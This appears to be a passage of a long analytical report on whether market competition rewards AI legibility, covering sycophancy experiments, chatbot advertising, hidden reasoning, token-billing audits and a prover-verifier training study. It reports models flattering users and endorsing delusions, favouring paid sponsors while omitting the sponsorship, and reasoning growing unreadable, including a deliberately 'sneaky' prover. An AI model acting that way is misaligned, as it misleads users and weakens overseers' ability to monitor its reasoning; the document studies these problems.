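Even a very large month-long test misses the taxpayer who discovers a mistake a year later. It can record the immediate pleasure of a compliment and the nuisance of reading a calculation, but much of the benefit of a correct answer comes after the test ends.

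Time spent is an even worse guide to legibility. A user may leave after one clear, checkable answer but ask four more questions after a confusing one. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, cites research by Moore and colleagues, who found that conversations tended to continue when chatbots endorsed users' delusions or told users they had some grand significance. This is a correlation, and people with strong delusions may talk for longer anyway. But a company that treated longer conversations as a success would be rewarding some very harmful ones.

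That doesn't mean companies are deliberately building chatbots this way. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion chatbots, separates harms researchers have observed from risks they have inferred from commercial incentives, and treats the inferred risks as hypotheses to test. The claim that engagement targets make chatbots more sycophantic is mostly inferred, although the GPT-4o episode shows how this can happen.

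### Users prefer agreement to disapproval

The best-known experiments on the appeal of sycophancy come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people who had answered similar requests for advice. Given posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, the models sided with the writer in 51% of the cases where the community had agreed the writer was in the wrong.

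Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. One of these also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The agreeable chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

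The table gives the estimated effect of an agreeable reply compared with a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Imagined dilemma, varying warmth | Imagined dilemma, varying source | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
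| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Agreement made people more willing to return and also changed how they meant to behave. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who were criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who were told they were right. A warmer style had no significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right, which suggests that removing the friendly tone would not solve the problem.

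Participants also rated the agreeable and critical chatbots as equally objective, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. Many didn't recognise the bias, perhaps because the agreeable replies used neutral, academic language and rarely told people outright that they were right. For example, one man had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and the reply said he seemed to have acted from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

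The study's finding closest to legibility is that the agreeable replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Readers can easily miss an omission like this, as most did in Park and colleagues' experiment. But Cheng and colleagues didn't vary how easy the advice was to check, so an agreeable reply that set out both sides might have been just as popular.

The study's design also limits what we can conclude about demand. It compared an agreeing chatbot with a disapproving one and included no neutral chatbot, partly because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so some people may have disliked the critical chatbot because its criticism was unfair. Participants also only said they would return, and people can say that without following through.

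### Extra sycophancy wins no extra demand

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring conclusion with a very different experiment. They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each, drawn from 30 tasks that economists commonly study, such as estimating someone's tax bill from a simplified schedule of rates or deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger.

Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone or talked to one of two chatbots for about three minutes. The baseline chatbot had instructions meant to imitate products such as ChatGPT. The other had the same instructions, plus one to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Each ran on either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2.

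The baseline chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann used an AI model to identify arguments in the transcripts, and its ratings correlated strongly with those of human assistants.

The baseline chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, although many people fear that such advice pushes users further towards what they already wanted to do. The average gap between their choices was 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot and 0.81 with the baseline chatbot. With the more sycophantic one, it was 1.00, about the same as with no chatbot. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected AI advice to widen the gap.

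After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and chose whether to use the same one or a different one for a later task. One of these choices took effect for a randomly chosen 1% of participants.

| Difference | Usefulness, from 1 to 5 | Enjoyment, from 1 to 5 | Wanted the same chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sycophantic instead of baseline | −0.07 | −0.03 | −1.5 percentage points |
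| GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o | +0.18 | +0.12 | +5.3 percentage points |

About 65% of participants wanted the same chatbot again, so a fall of 1.5 points is very small, and it could be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 3 points to almost no change. This rules out a substantial rise, so a company would have gained nothing in this setting by adding more sycophancy. The newer model had a larger effect on all three measures. Participants didn't know which model they were using, so their preference for GPT-5.2 is useful evidence to weigh against the public protests over GPT-4o.

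Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the same 60 opening messages, two for each task, to 102 other models sold by 17 companies. All of them gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but about three quarters were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot. Since 2024, the share of supporting considerations has fallen by a statistically insignificant 0.24 percentage points a year. The reported uncertainty allows for a rise of up to about 1.3 points a year, but not a rapid one.

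These results cover only each model's first reply, and sycophancy can build up over a long conversation. The trend also counts every model equally, however many users it has, so an update like the one OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 could have reached hundreds of millions of people without noticeably changing the trend.

The experiment gives some indirect evidence about demand for content that users can check. The more sycophantic chatbot mentioned fewer objective facts and, in tasks with a correct answer, gave that answer less often. Participants found it slightly less useful. This may be because they wanted the missing information or just because the chatbot irritated them, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Participants were also more eager to consult a chatbot on complex tasks and those with a correct answer than on moral ones, so they seem to have wanted help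 more than reassurance. Talking to the baseline chatbot made their answers 0.12 standard deviations more accurate.

### Are chatbots already as agreeable as users want?

The two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred roughly the current level of sycophancy to open disapproval, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that people slightly preferred it to a more extreme level. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found the amount of validation that users like best.

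Their data are consistent with this but leave a wide range of possibilities. Suppose users like a chatbot less the further its share of supporting considerations is from their ideal, equally in both directions. If they prefer a chatbot with 62% supporting considerations to one with 77%, their ideal must be below the midpoint, 69.5%. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure supporting considerations, but suppose their critical chatbot would have scored 20%. Users preferred 62% to that as well, so their ideal must be above 41%. It could be 62%, or it could be an even-handed 50%, in which case a company could win customers by making its chatbot less sycophantic.

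Conlon and Schwardmann never tested a chatbot less sycophantic than their baseline, so nobody knows which of these is right. A direct test would offer people several levels of sycophancy, from even-handed to extreme, on both personal conflicts and factual tasks. People could easily want more validation after falling out with a friend than when estimating a tax bill.

How much flattery people want also differs from person to person. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit community for ChatGPT users. Some people complained about the praise at the start of every answer. Others, especially people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, sought affirmation. Noshin and colleagues selected their sample by searching for words related to flattery,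 so it can't show how common either group is. But if users differ this much, a company may gain most by adjusting its chatbot to each of them. In that case, an average preference for moderate flattery wouldn't protect the people who want the most agreement.

The kind of sycophancy also matters. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment by Yuan Sun and Ting Wang in which people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Each chatbot either paid compliments or stayed neutral, and either shifted its opinion towards the user's or kept its original view. Compliments combined with a shifting opinion made people sceptical. When the tone was neutral, people often found the chatbot that changed its opinion more authentic.

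If this holds more widely, competition could remove the gushing praise that embarrassed OpenAI but leave the quieter habit of agreeing with the user. That would make answers harder to judge, because obvious praise at least gives readers a reason to be careful. A chatbot could reduce the problem by giving the facts behind its original answer, so that the user would notice if it changed that answer without a new reason.

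Some of the Reddit users devised their own tests for sycophancy. They put the same question to another chatbot, asked it again in different words, or proposed a bad idea to see whether ChatGPT would object. One user tried weak business plans and found that ChatGPT supported them all. These tests compare an answer with something outside it, without requiring the user to read the model's reasoning. Consulting a second chatbot also makes switching more likely, since users may find that they prefer it.

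Conlon and Schwardmann propose another reason why sycophancy may bring companies little advantage, which is that experienced users expect it and discount it, much as employers discount glowing references. In their experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further away from their initial leaning after talking to the baseline chatbot than less frequent users did. But users who discount flattery also have less reason to leave because of it. This supports Cheng and colleagues' argument that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce sycophancy, even if those forces aren't increasing it.

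### When an advertiser pays for persuasion

Advertising lets a chatbot company earn money from people who want to influence its users. OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that more than 100,000 advertisers had used them by October, up from the 20,000 that The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives for late August. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google is extending ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, to ten more countries and showing them after follow-up questions in the United States. A Google DeepMind job listing suggests that ads based on users' conversations are also coming to the Gemini chatbot, according to *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026).

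A chatbot can show ads without letting them influence its answers. In ChatGPT, one system writes the reply and another chooses the ad, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching ads, while a language model interprets what the user wants and suggests candidates. An auction then decides which ads appear, as Osmundson (2026) explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. The ads are labeled. As long as the two systems stay separate, advertisers buy a place next to the answer but have no say in its content.

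Even separate ads give a company some reason to keep people talking, because each follow-up question is another chance to show an ad, and an answer that settles the matter at once leads to fewer follow-ups. But people who stop trusting the answers may leave and see no ads.

The incentive is stronger if sponsorship can affect what the chatbot recommends. Suppose it can recommend a $200 flight that pays no commission or a similar $380 flight that pays 10%, and users buy whatever it recommends. The expensive flight earns the company $38. If users who notice the bias leave, and each would have brought in $200 of future profit, recommending the expensive flight is profitable as long as fewer than 19% of users notice. Showing both prices side by side would make users more likely to notice, so a company that sells biased recommendations loses money by making them easy to check.

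Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants, with instructions suggesting that they prioritize certain sponsored airlines. When a user wanted a recommendation and the sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the alternative, 18 of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

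In a second experiment, the user had already chosen a flight from an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative, and some did so almost every time. Wu and colleagues used another AI model to check for false statements about prices, flight times or stops, and found none. When the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they left out its price 21% of the time on average and didn't disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time. The models that left out the price most often were mostly older or weaker ones.

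Claude 4.5 Opus always gave the price and almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user had asked for, but it left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time. A traveller could check everything it said about the flight, find it all correct, and still not know why the chatbot had mentioned that flight. The answer would be legible but would leave out part of what produced it. Faithfulness therefore matters to ordinary customers when a chatbot makes recommendations, and a company can easily provide the most important part of it by labelling the sponsorship.

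The experiment shows how models behave when a company asks them to favour sponsors, but it doesn't show that chatbot companies make such requests. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Telling them to put the customer first helped in many cases, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended the sponsored flight more often when given that instruction. A company that wanted to protect its users would therefore have to test each model rather than rely on the instruction alone.

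OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, which it describes in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Users who click on an ad can chat with a chatbot sponsored by the advertiser. They at least know who is paying. But the advertiser will probably judge the chatbot by its sales, and El and Zou's experiments suggest that training a model to win over shoppers can make it slightly less truthful.

Advertisers expect results, which they can measure by counting clicks and purchases. In August 2026, advertising agencies were complaining that they weren't seeing results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). This pressure could push a chatbot company towards more persuasive formats.

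Users have less leverage. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads To India* (2026) reports that ChatGPT shows ads on its free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, but not on its more expensive plans. So the people who see ads pay OpenAI little or nothing. If someone on the free plan catches a misleading recommendation, they have no subscription to cancel, and if they leave, the company loses only the revenue from the ads it would have shown them.

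## Why do AI companies show or hide their models' reasoning?

AI companies' decisions to show or hide their models' reasoning provide a rough natural experiment on whether customers reward companies for showing it. In the nine months before May 2025, OpenAI hid its models' reasoning, DeepSeek displayed all of its model's, and OpenAI then showed a little more. That May, Google stopped showing people the raw reasoning of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Paying customers who object to such changes can cancel, and one subscriber announced on a Google forum that they had done so and urged others to do the same.

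### From o1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and showed users only a summary of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives competitive advantage, user experience and monitoring as reasons. OpenAI hoped to read the raw reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating its user. This requires the model to write freely, so OpenAI couldn't train the reasoning to follow its policies or to please people, and it didn't want to show users reasoning without that training. It admitted that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages, and tried to make up for them by teaching o1 to repeat useful ideas from it in its answers.

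OpenAI already knew that visible reasoning impressed people. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that watching the model reason live was usually the "aha" moment in briefings before the release, according to Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025).

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and let everyone read all of its reasoning. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI began showing a more detailed account of the reasoning of o3-mini, its newest model. The company told TechRadar that users had said following the reasoning helped them make decisions and trust the answers (*OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*). OpenAI still rewrote the reasoning before showing it, removing unsafe content and simplifying complex ideas, and some users immediately complained that they wanted the original. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief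 product officer, had written that showing everything "leads to competitive distillation", but that power users wanted it (quoted in Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*).

Other American companies then moved towards OpenAI's position. Anthropic had let people read the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it switched to summaries with Claude 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes the summaries as a way of preventing misuse. Google also switched to summaries that month in the Gemini app and in AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models.

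Developers objected that they could no longer tell why a model had failed. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, replied in the forum thread *Massive Regression* that very few people read the reasoning in the Gemini app, so hiding it made the app better. He accepted that developers had good uses for it and said Google could explore bringing it back to AI Studio. In another reply, Google conceded that the current summaries were not detailed enough for developers to debug their instructions and check the model's assumptions.

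### What customers can read in late 2026

Google did not bring it back. None of the three large American companies now gives developers the raw reasoning of its main models.

| Developer | Raw reasoning | Summary | What the developer sends back so the model can continue its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hidden | Only on request | Encrypted reasoning, or a reference to reasoning that OpenAI has stored |
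| Anthropic | Hidden | Only on request for newer models | Encrypted reasoning |
| Google | Hidden | Optional, and sometimes empty | An encrypted "signature" |
| DeepSeek and other open-weight developers | Visible | Not needed | Plain text |

OpenAI may also ask organisations to verify their identity before they can get reasoning summaries from its latest models. Some of Anthropic's newer models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, every reasoning step comes with a signature, while the summary depends on the settings and on how much the model reasoned.

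An open-weight developer publishes its model, so anyone can run it on their own computer and read everything it writes. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, includes a model's reasoning by default if the model outputs it. *What Is Reasoning*, a developer's essay from August 2026, confirms that open-weight models still reveal their reasoning, but adds that this reasoning can be long and confusing.

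### What a company gains and loses by showing reasoning

Suppose a company earns $100 in profit, an invented figure, when it shows none of its model's reasoning. It is considering showing users either a summary or the raw text.

| Effect on profit | Summary | Raw reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sales from greater trust and usefulness | +$4 | +$5 |
| Sales lost to rivals that copy the model | −$0.50 | −$3 |
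| Cost of summarising, or of embarrassing and unsafe text | −$0.50 | −$1 |
| Total | +$3 | +$1 |

The company profits more from showing raw reasoning than from showing nothing, but it profits most from showing a summary. Extra sales from raw reasoning would have to exceed $7 for the company to choose it over a summary. That choice depends on how much more customers value raw reasoning than a summary, and Fernandes and colleagues found that people trusted and enjoyed a chatbot about equally with either.

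Now suppose the company publishes its model for anyone to download. Rivals can already copy the model, so showing its reasoning loses no further sales. With the same customers, the company earns an extra $4 if it shows the raw reasoning and $3.50 if it shows a summary, so it shows the raw reasoning. DeepSeek and OpenAI could therefore have made opposite choices even if their customers wanted the same thing.

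The danger of copying is real, though most of the evidence comes from companies that want protection from it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The same month, OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to Seetharaman and Arámburo (2026) in *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models*. Just Security adds that Google found similar attempts against Gemini, and that the campaign against Claude targeted its reasoning as well as its other abilities. By April the White House had taken up the complaint in a memo, according to ASIS International.

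Hiding a model's reasoning makes the model harder to copy but doesn't prevent copying, because rivals can also train on its answers. An answer detailed enough for a customer to check is probably good training material too. So far, AI companies have mostly restricted access to the reasoning but let customers ask for sources and calculations.

A company could try to sell raw reasoning at a higher price, only to the developers who need it. But the customer willing to pay most might be a rival that plans to copy the model. If copying would cost the company $500 million and one buyer in a thousand would do it, the company would have to charge each buyer an extra $500,000 to break even. Few developers would pay that to make debugging easier. Careful vetting would lower the price, but vetting at scale seems difficult, given the 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

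Companies might also hide their models' reasoning to avoid embarrassment, even if no rival wanted to copy it. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, said in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* that R1 wrote 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem. He said a cynic might conclude that OpenAI hid its models' reasoning so that nobody would notice how incoherent it was.

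OpenAI's argument about monitoring is stronger than it may look, although a company could show users the reasoning and still leave it out of training. That would take some discipline. If users voted on answers with the reasoning in view, their votes would partly reflect how the reasoning read, and a screenshot of an offensive passage would give the company a reason to train such passages away. The model might then learn to write more acceptable reasoning without behaving any better. If the company shows customers a summary instead, it can polish the summary and leave the original reasoning alone. At Anthropic, for instance, the model that did the reasoning never sees the summary. Hiding the raw reasoning from customers may therefore help keep it useful for the company's own monitoring.

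### What a summary leaves out

Some summaries are enough to check an answer. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary of Claude's reasoning gives every step:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147

462 = 3 × 147 + 21

147 = 7 × 21 + 0

Anyone who knows the method can confirm in a minute that the answer is 21.

OpenAI gives an example in which a user asks for the capital of France. The summary of the model's reasoning runs to several sentences, which describe the question as straightforward and the answer as well known, and suggest adding a hint of the city's charm. It includes no source or fact that would help a reader check that the capital is Paris. A reader hardly needs one for this question, but a summary in the same style could sound just as thoughtful when accompanying a wrong tax figure.

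OpenAI and Google write summaries of their models' reasoning to be easy to read, but users may miss a mistake if the summary drops the detail that contains it. Kambhampati compares a good summary to the explanation of a teacher who solves a problem with many false starts and then presents the solution in the way students will find clearest. This explanation can teach the solution well, but if the teacher misread the problem, the omitted false starts might have been the only sign of the error.

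Developers have the most use for the details of a model's reasoning. In TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3's reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1*, a developer describes a test in which R1 failed, but its reasoning showed that the software that fetched the data was at fault. In the same situation, o1 gave a wrong answer and explained its reasoning vaguely. The developer considered o1 slightly better at handling messy data but still preferred R1 for real applications because its errors were easier to trace.

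The same developer then tried OpenAI's more detailed summaries. The model had to calculate the value of a portfolio that put $140 a month into seven technology stocks, using a messy file that also contained other companies. The summary showed which stocks the model had included, how it had split the money and how it had found each month's price. These details were useful for checking the answer, so OpenAI's change gave some customers more than reassurance. The change also let OpenAI meet part of the demand that R1 had exposed without releasing the original reasoning text.

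### Paying for text that customers can't count

Developers who use these models through an API pay by the token, including for hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI, a request can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. If the model reaches its length limit while still reasoning, the developer pays but gets no answer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *CoIn* that reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one.

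A company that reports more reasoning tokens than its model used is overcharging, in the sense used in credence-goods theory. Suppose an answer of 300 tokens needs 6,000 tokens of reasoning, and the company charges $10 per million tokens for both. The request costs 6.3 cents. If the company reports 9,000 tokens of reasoning, the customer pays 9.3 cents for the same answer. Over a million requests, the difference is $30,000.

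A company could also do unnecessary work, known in the theory as overtreatment. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested five ways a company could lengthen a model's output and found that all of them raised the bill substantially while the answers stayed about as useful. Such padding can directly harm legibility because readers have more text to get through.

These experiments show that a dishonest company could inflate its bills, but they aren't evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google does so. Competition also gives customers some protection. A business that sends a million similar requests can compare what each company charges for the whole job, regardless of how many tokens each reports. Overcharging was harmless for the same reason in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model with liability. Customers whose requests vary a lot have less protection, since they can't easily tell whether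 a bill is high because the company overcharged or because that month's requests were harder.

### Can anyone audit the bill?

Even when customers can see the text, they may not be able to confirm the token count, because the same words can be split into tokens in different ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) proves that a company has no incentive to misreport the split only if each token's price is proportional to its number of characters. Under that pricing, a 1,200-character passage costs the same whether the company reports 300 tokens or 330. A company could switch to this system and keep its average profit margin. But customers still couldn't check the charge for hidden reasoning, because they can't count its characters.

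Several groups have therefore designed audits for hidden text. In the system proposed by Sun and colleagues, the company turns each token of reasoning into a numerical fingerprint and commits to the full set before anyone asks for an audit. An outside auditor then inspects a sample to check that the tokens exist and are relevant to the answer. In tests, the system caught up to 94.7% of inflated bills while exposing less than 4% of the tokens, but it caught only 40.1% when 10% of the tokens were fake.

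*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) proposes a way to audit bills for hidden reasoning without seeing the hidden text. A separate model reads the question and the answer, estimates how much reasoning the answer should have taken, and flags bills that are far from the estimate.

*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that both approaches have a serious weakness. The auditor relies on material from the company it is auditing, so a dishonest company can prepare material that passes. In the most permissive case, Hoque and colleagues inflated the reported amount of reasoning by an average of 1,469% without detection, which would turn an honest bill of $100 into one of about $1,569. Real customers would surely notice that. It may be more worrying that a company could overstate the amount of reasoning by 50.85% even when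 the user could read all of it, because this means that displaying the text wouldn't guarantee an honest bill.

Two later designs try to avoid this weakness. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* proposes a test that customers can run using only the answers they receive. A padded answer is hard to pad further, so if an instruction to write more adds little length, the answer was probably padded already. For example, the instruction might lengthen an unpadded answer from 400 tokens to 700, but a padded one only from 700 to 750.

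Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, instead make the bill verifiable. Their system, TokenProv, covers jobs in which a customer's software calls models through an intermediary. The customer signs a spending limit, and each company signs a record when it passes on or accepts a request. An auditor then matches these records with the charges one by one, which exposes a request the intermediary billed twice. The company running the model also has to show that each token count belongs to its request, using either secure hardware that certifies which program ran or a cryptographic proof.

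With signed receipts, TokenProv ran at 94% to 107% of normal speed and added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing to each request. It rejected all 1,600 fraudulent requests in the tests. Full proofs of a large model's work would be much more demanding, so the system lets companies postpone them until somebody asks for an audit.

TokenProv is designed to keep the private contents confidential, so a company could in principle prove that its bill is accurate without revealing its model's reasoning to rivals. Fear of distillation therefore doesn't justify a bill that customers can't check. But the company has to cooperate, and it gains by doing so only if enough customers prefer companies whose bills they can verify.

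### Encrypted reasoning and the cost of switching

Hidden reasoning also makes it harder for customers to change supplier. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps over a long job, and it works better if it can use its earlier reasoning. Companies that won't show developers this reasoning either return it encrypted or store it themselves. If it is encrypted, the developer sends it back with the next request, and only the company that created it can read it. A developer who moves to a rival halfway through a job can take the visible messages and results but not the reasoning behind them.

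The loss can be large. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, published by Mozilla.ai, cites a test in which OpenAI let its GPT-5.6 Sol model keep its hidden reasoning between steps and automatically condensed long conversations. The model's score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI changed both settings at once, so the test doesn't show how much the kept reasoning contributed. Mozilla.ai also has an interest here, because it is building an open-source tool to help developers avoid this kind of dependence.

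Suppose a job costs $10 and is half finished, and a rival company charges 30% less for the same work. Finishing the job with the rival would cost $3.50 instead of $5. But if the rival's model first has to redo the original model's reasoning, and that adds $2, the total is $5.50 and the customer stays. The customer avoids this extra cost by waiting until the job is over, so the next job can go to the cheaper company. The cost matters more as jobs get longer. Developers who switch may also have to rebuild software that they wrote around one company's system.

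The companies have tightened these rules as they try to prevent distillation. OpenAI discards the reasoning if a developer switches to another model family, a less capable model or another organisation's account. On four recent Claude models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. Anthropic also requires developers to send back the earlier conversation unchanged. This rule applies to all accounts on its newest models and to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on several others. If developers change the conversation, the request fails unless they have agreed to drop the affected reasoning, which can make the model use many more tokens. Google Cloud also rejects some requests that lack the encrypted signature.

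The same rules also benefit customers. They help to protect private information if a conversation leaks, and an unchanged conversation is cheaper and faster to process. Anthropic has also built tools for the most common edits. Still, the developer Goedecke objects that OpenAI presents the newer of its two interfaces as faster and easier when, in his view, its real purpose is to work around the company's decision to conceal the reasoning. Whatever the companies intend, hidden reasoning now makes it harder for customers who dislike it to leave.

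### Did customers reward visible reasoning?

Google's users certainly complained. The subscriber who had cancelled told others to "vote with your dollars", and the post received 40 likes.

 

Other developers in *Massive Regression* said they would move their applications to different models unless the raw reasoning came back. But such a thread mostly attracts angry users, and nobody has counted how many left. Some of the developers were also unhappy with a new model version Google had released at about the same time, so even a fall in use would have been hard to attribute to the summaries.

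Google's later behaviour is better evidence. It had acknowledged that developers needed the raw text and could see how many customers left, yet more than a year later it still offers only summaries. Either few customers left, or Google thought losing them would hurt it less than helping its rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI could also see their own sales, and both have since added restrictions. So the pressure to hide raw reasoning has been stronger than customers' demand to see it.

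Demand had some effect on OpenAI's response to R1. The company changed its reasoning display within weeks, and mentioned both user feedback and what power users wanted. It may have been worried about losing customers, or only about looking secretive beside a Chinese rival. OpenAI also gave up little by making the change, because a longer summary revealed much less than the original text would have.

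R1's popularity is weak evidence that people will pay for visible reasoning, because R1 was also open and cheap. According to TechTalks, R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens on DeepSeek's own servers, compared with $60 for o1. At that price, R1 would have attracted customers even with its reasoning hidden.

The comparison with o3-mini is more useful. OpenAI charged $4.40 for it, while American companies that hosted R1 charged about $7 to $8. Customers who couldn't send data to China and still chose R1 paid roughly 60% to 80% more per token. Some may have paid to see the reasoning, as the developer who used it to trace errors might have. Others will have wanted a model they could modify or run on their own machines, which o3-mini didn't allow. There is no way to tell how many customers were in each group without sales figures or a host that sold the same open model with and without its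 reasoning.

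## Does competition on performance and price make reasoning harder to read?

Customers who compare AI models can measure how often each one is right, how fast it answers and what a finished job costs. They can't compare the raw reasoning of models from the large American companies, because those companies don't show it to them. A company competing for these customers will train its models to be accurate and economical, which may make the raw reasoning harder to read even though nobody asked for that.

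### What training on final answers rewards

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, so a program can check each final answer. In the simplest version, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, whatever the model wrote before it. If clear and garbled reasoning both lead to the right answer 70% of the time, both get an average reward of 0.7, and training favours neither. The reasoning starts out readable because the model learned to write from human text, but this reward does nothing to keep it readable.

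Cost can add a push in one direction. Some developers subtract a small penalty k for every token of reasoning:

reward = correctness − k × number of tokens.

Suppose k, the penalty per token, is 0.00005. Reasoning that takes 4,000 tokens and succeeds 72% of the time gets an average reward of 0.72 − 0.20 = 0.52. Reasoning that takes 1,500 tokens and succeeds 68% of the time gets 0.68 − 0.075 = 0.605, so training moves the model towards shorter reasoning.

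Customers have good reason to want shorter reasoning, because it costs less. At $10 per million tokens, a million requests cost $40,000 with the longer reasoning and $15,000 with the shorter. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that many businesses have been complaining about the cost of the most advanced models.

Most people would rather check ten tidy lines than five pages of false starts, so shorter reasoning isn't always harder to read. Shortening is a problem when a model saves tokens by leaving out steps that the reader needs. Park and colleagues found that readers are poor at noticing missing steps.

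### A game between provers and a verifier

In the best-known experiment on this problem, from 2024, Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. They first trained a model on school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. It became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them, especially on problems the model often got wrong. Rewarding accuracy was enough to make the solutions harder to read, even without any pressure to save tokens.

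Kirchner and colleagues then tried to keep the solutions readable with a prover-verifier game. A small model, the verifier, scores how likely a solution is to be right. A much larger model, the prover, writes the solutions and has instructions to be either helpful or sneaky. Training goes in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to give right solutions higher scores than wrong ones, using examples from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
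2. The helpful prover learns to write right solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover learns to write wrong ones that it accepts.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training examples, and the next round begins.

In the version that worked best, the reward depends on v, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for other attempts at the same problem. If v is above zero, the prover gets v when the solution suits its role and −v when it doesn't. If v is zero or below, the prover gets −1. The helpful prover therefore gets −1 for a correct solution that the verifier scores at or below average, so its solutions have to be clear as well as correct.

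The verifier in the main experiment had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, and verifiers with up to about a sixtieth worked similarly. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the provers were weak. A verifier as large as the prover didn't work either, because the provers' solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that better settings would have made these two sizes work.

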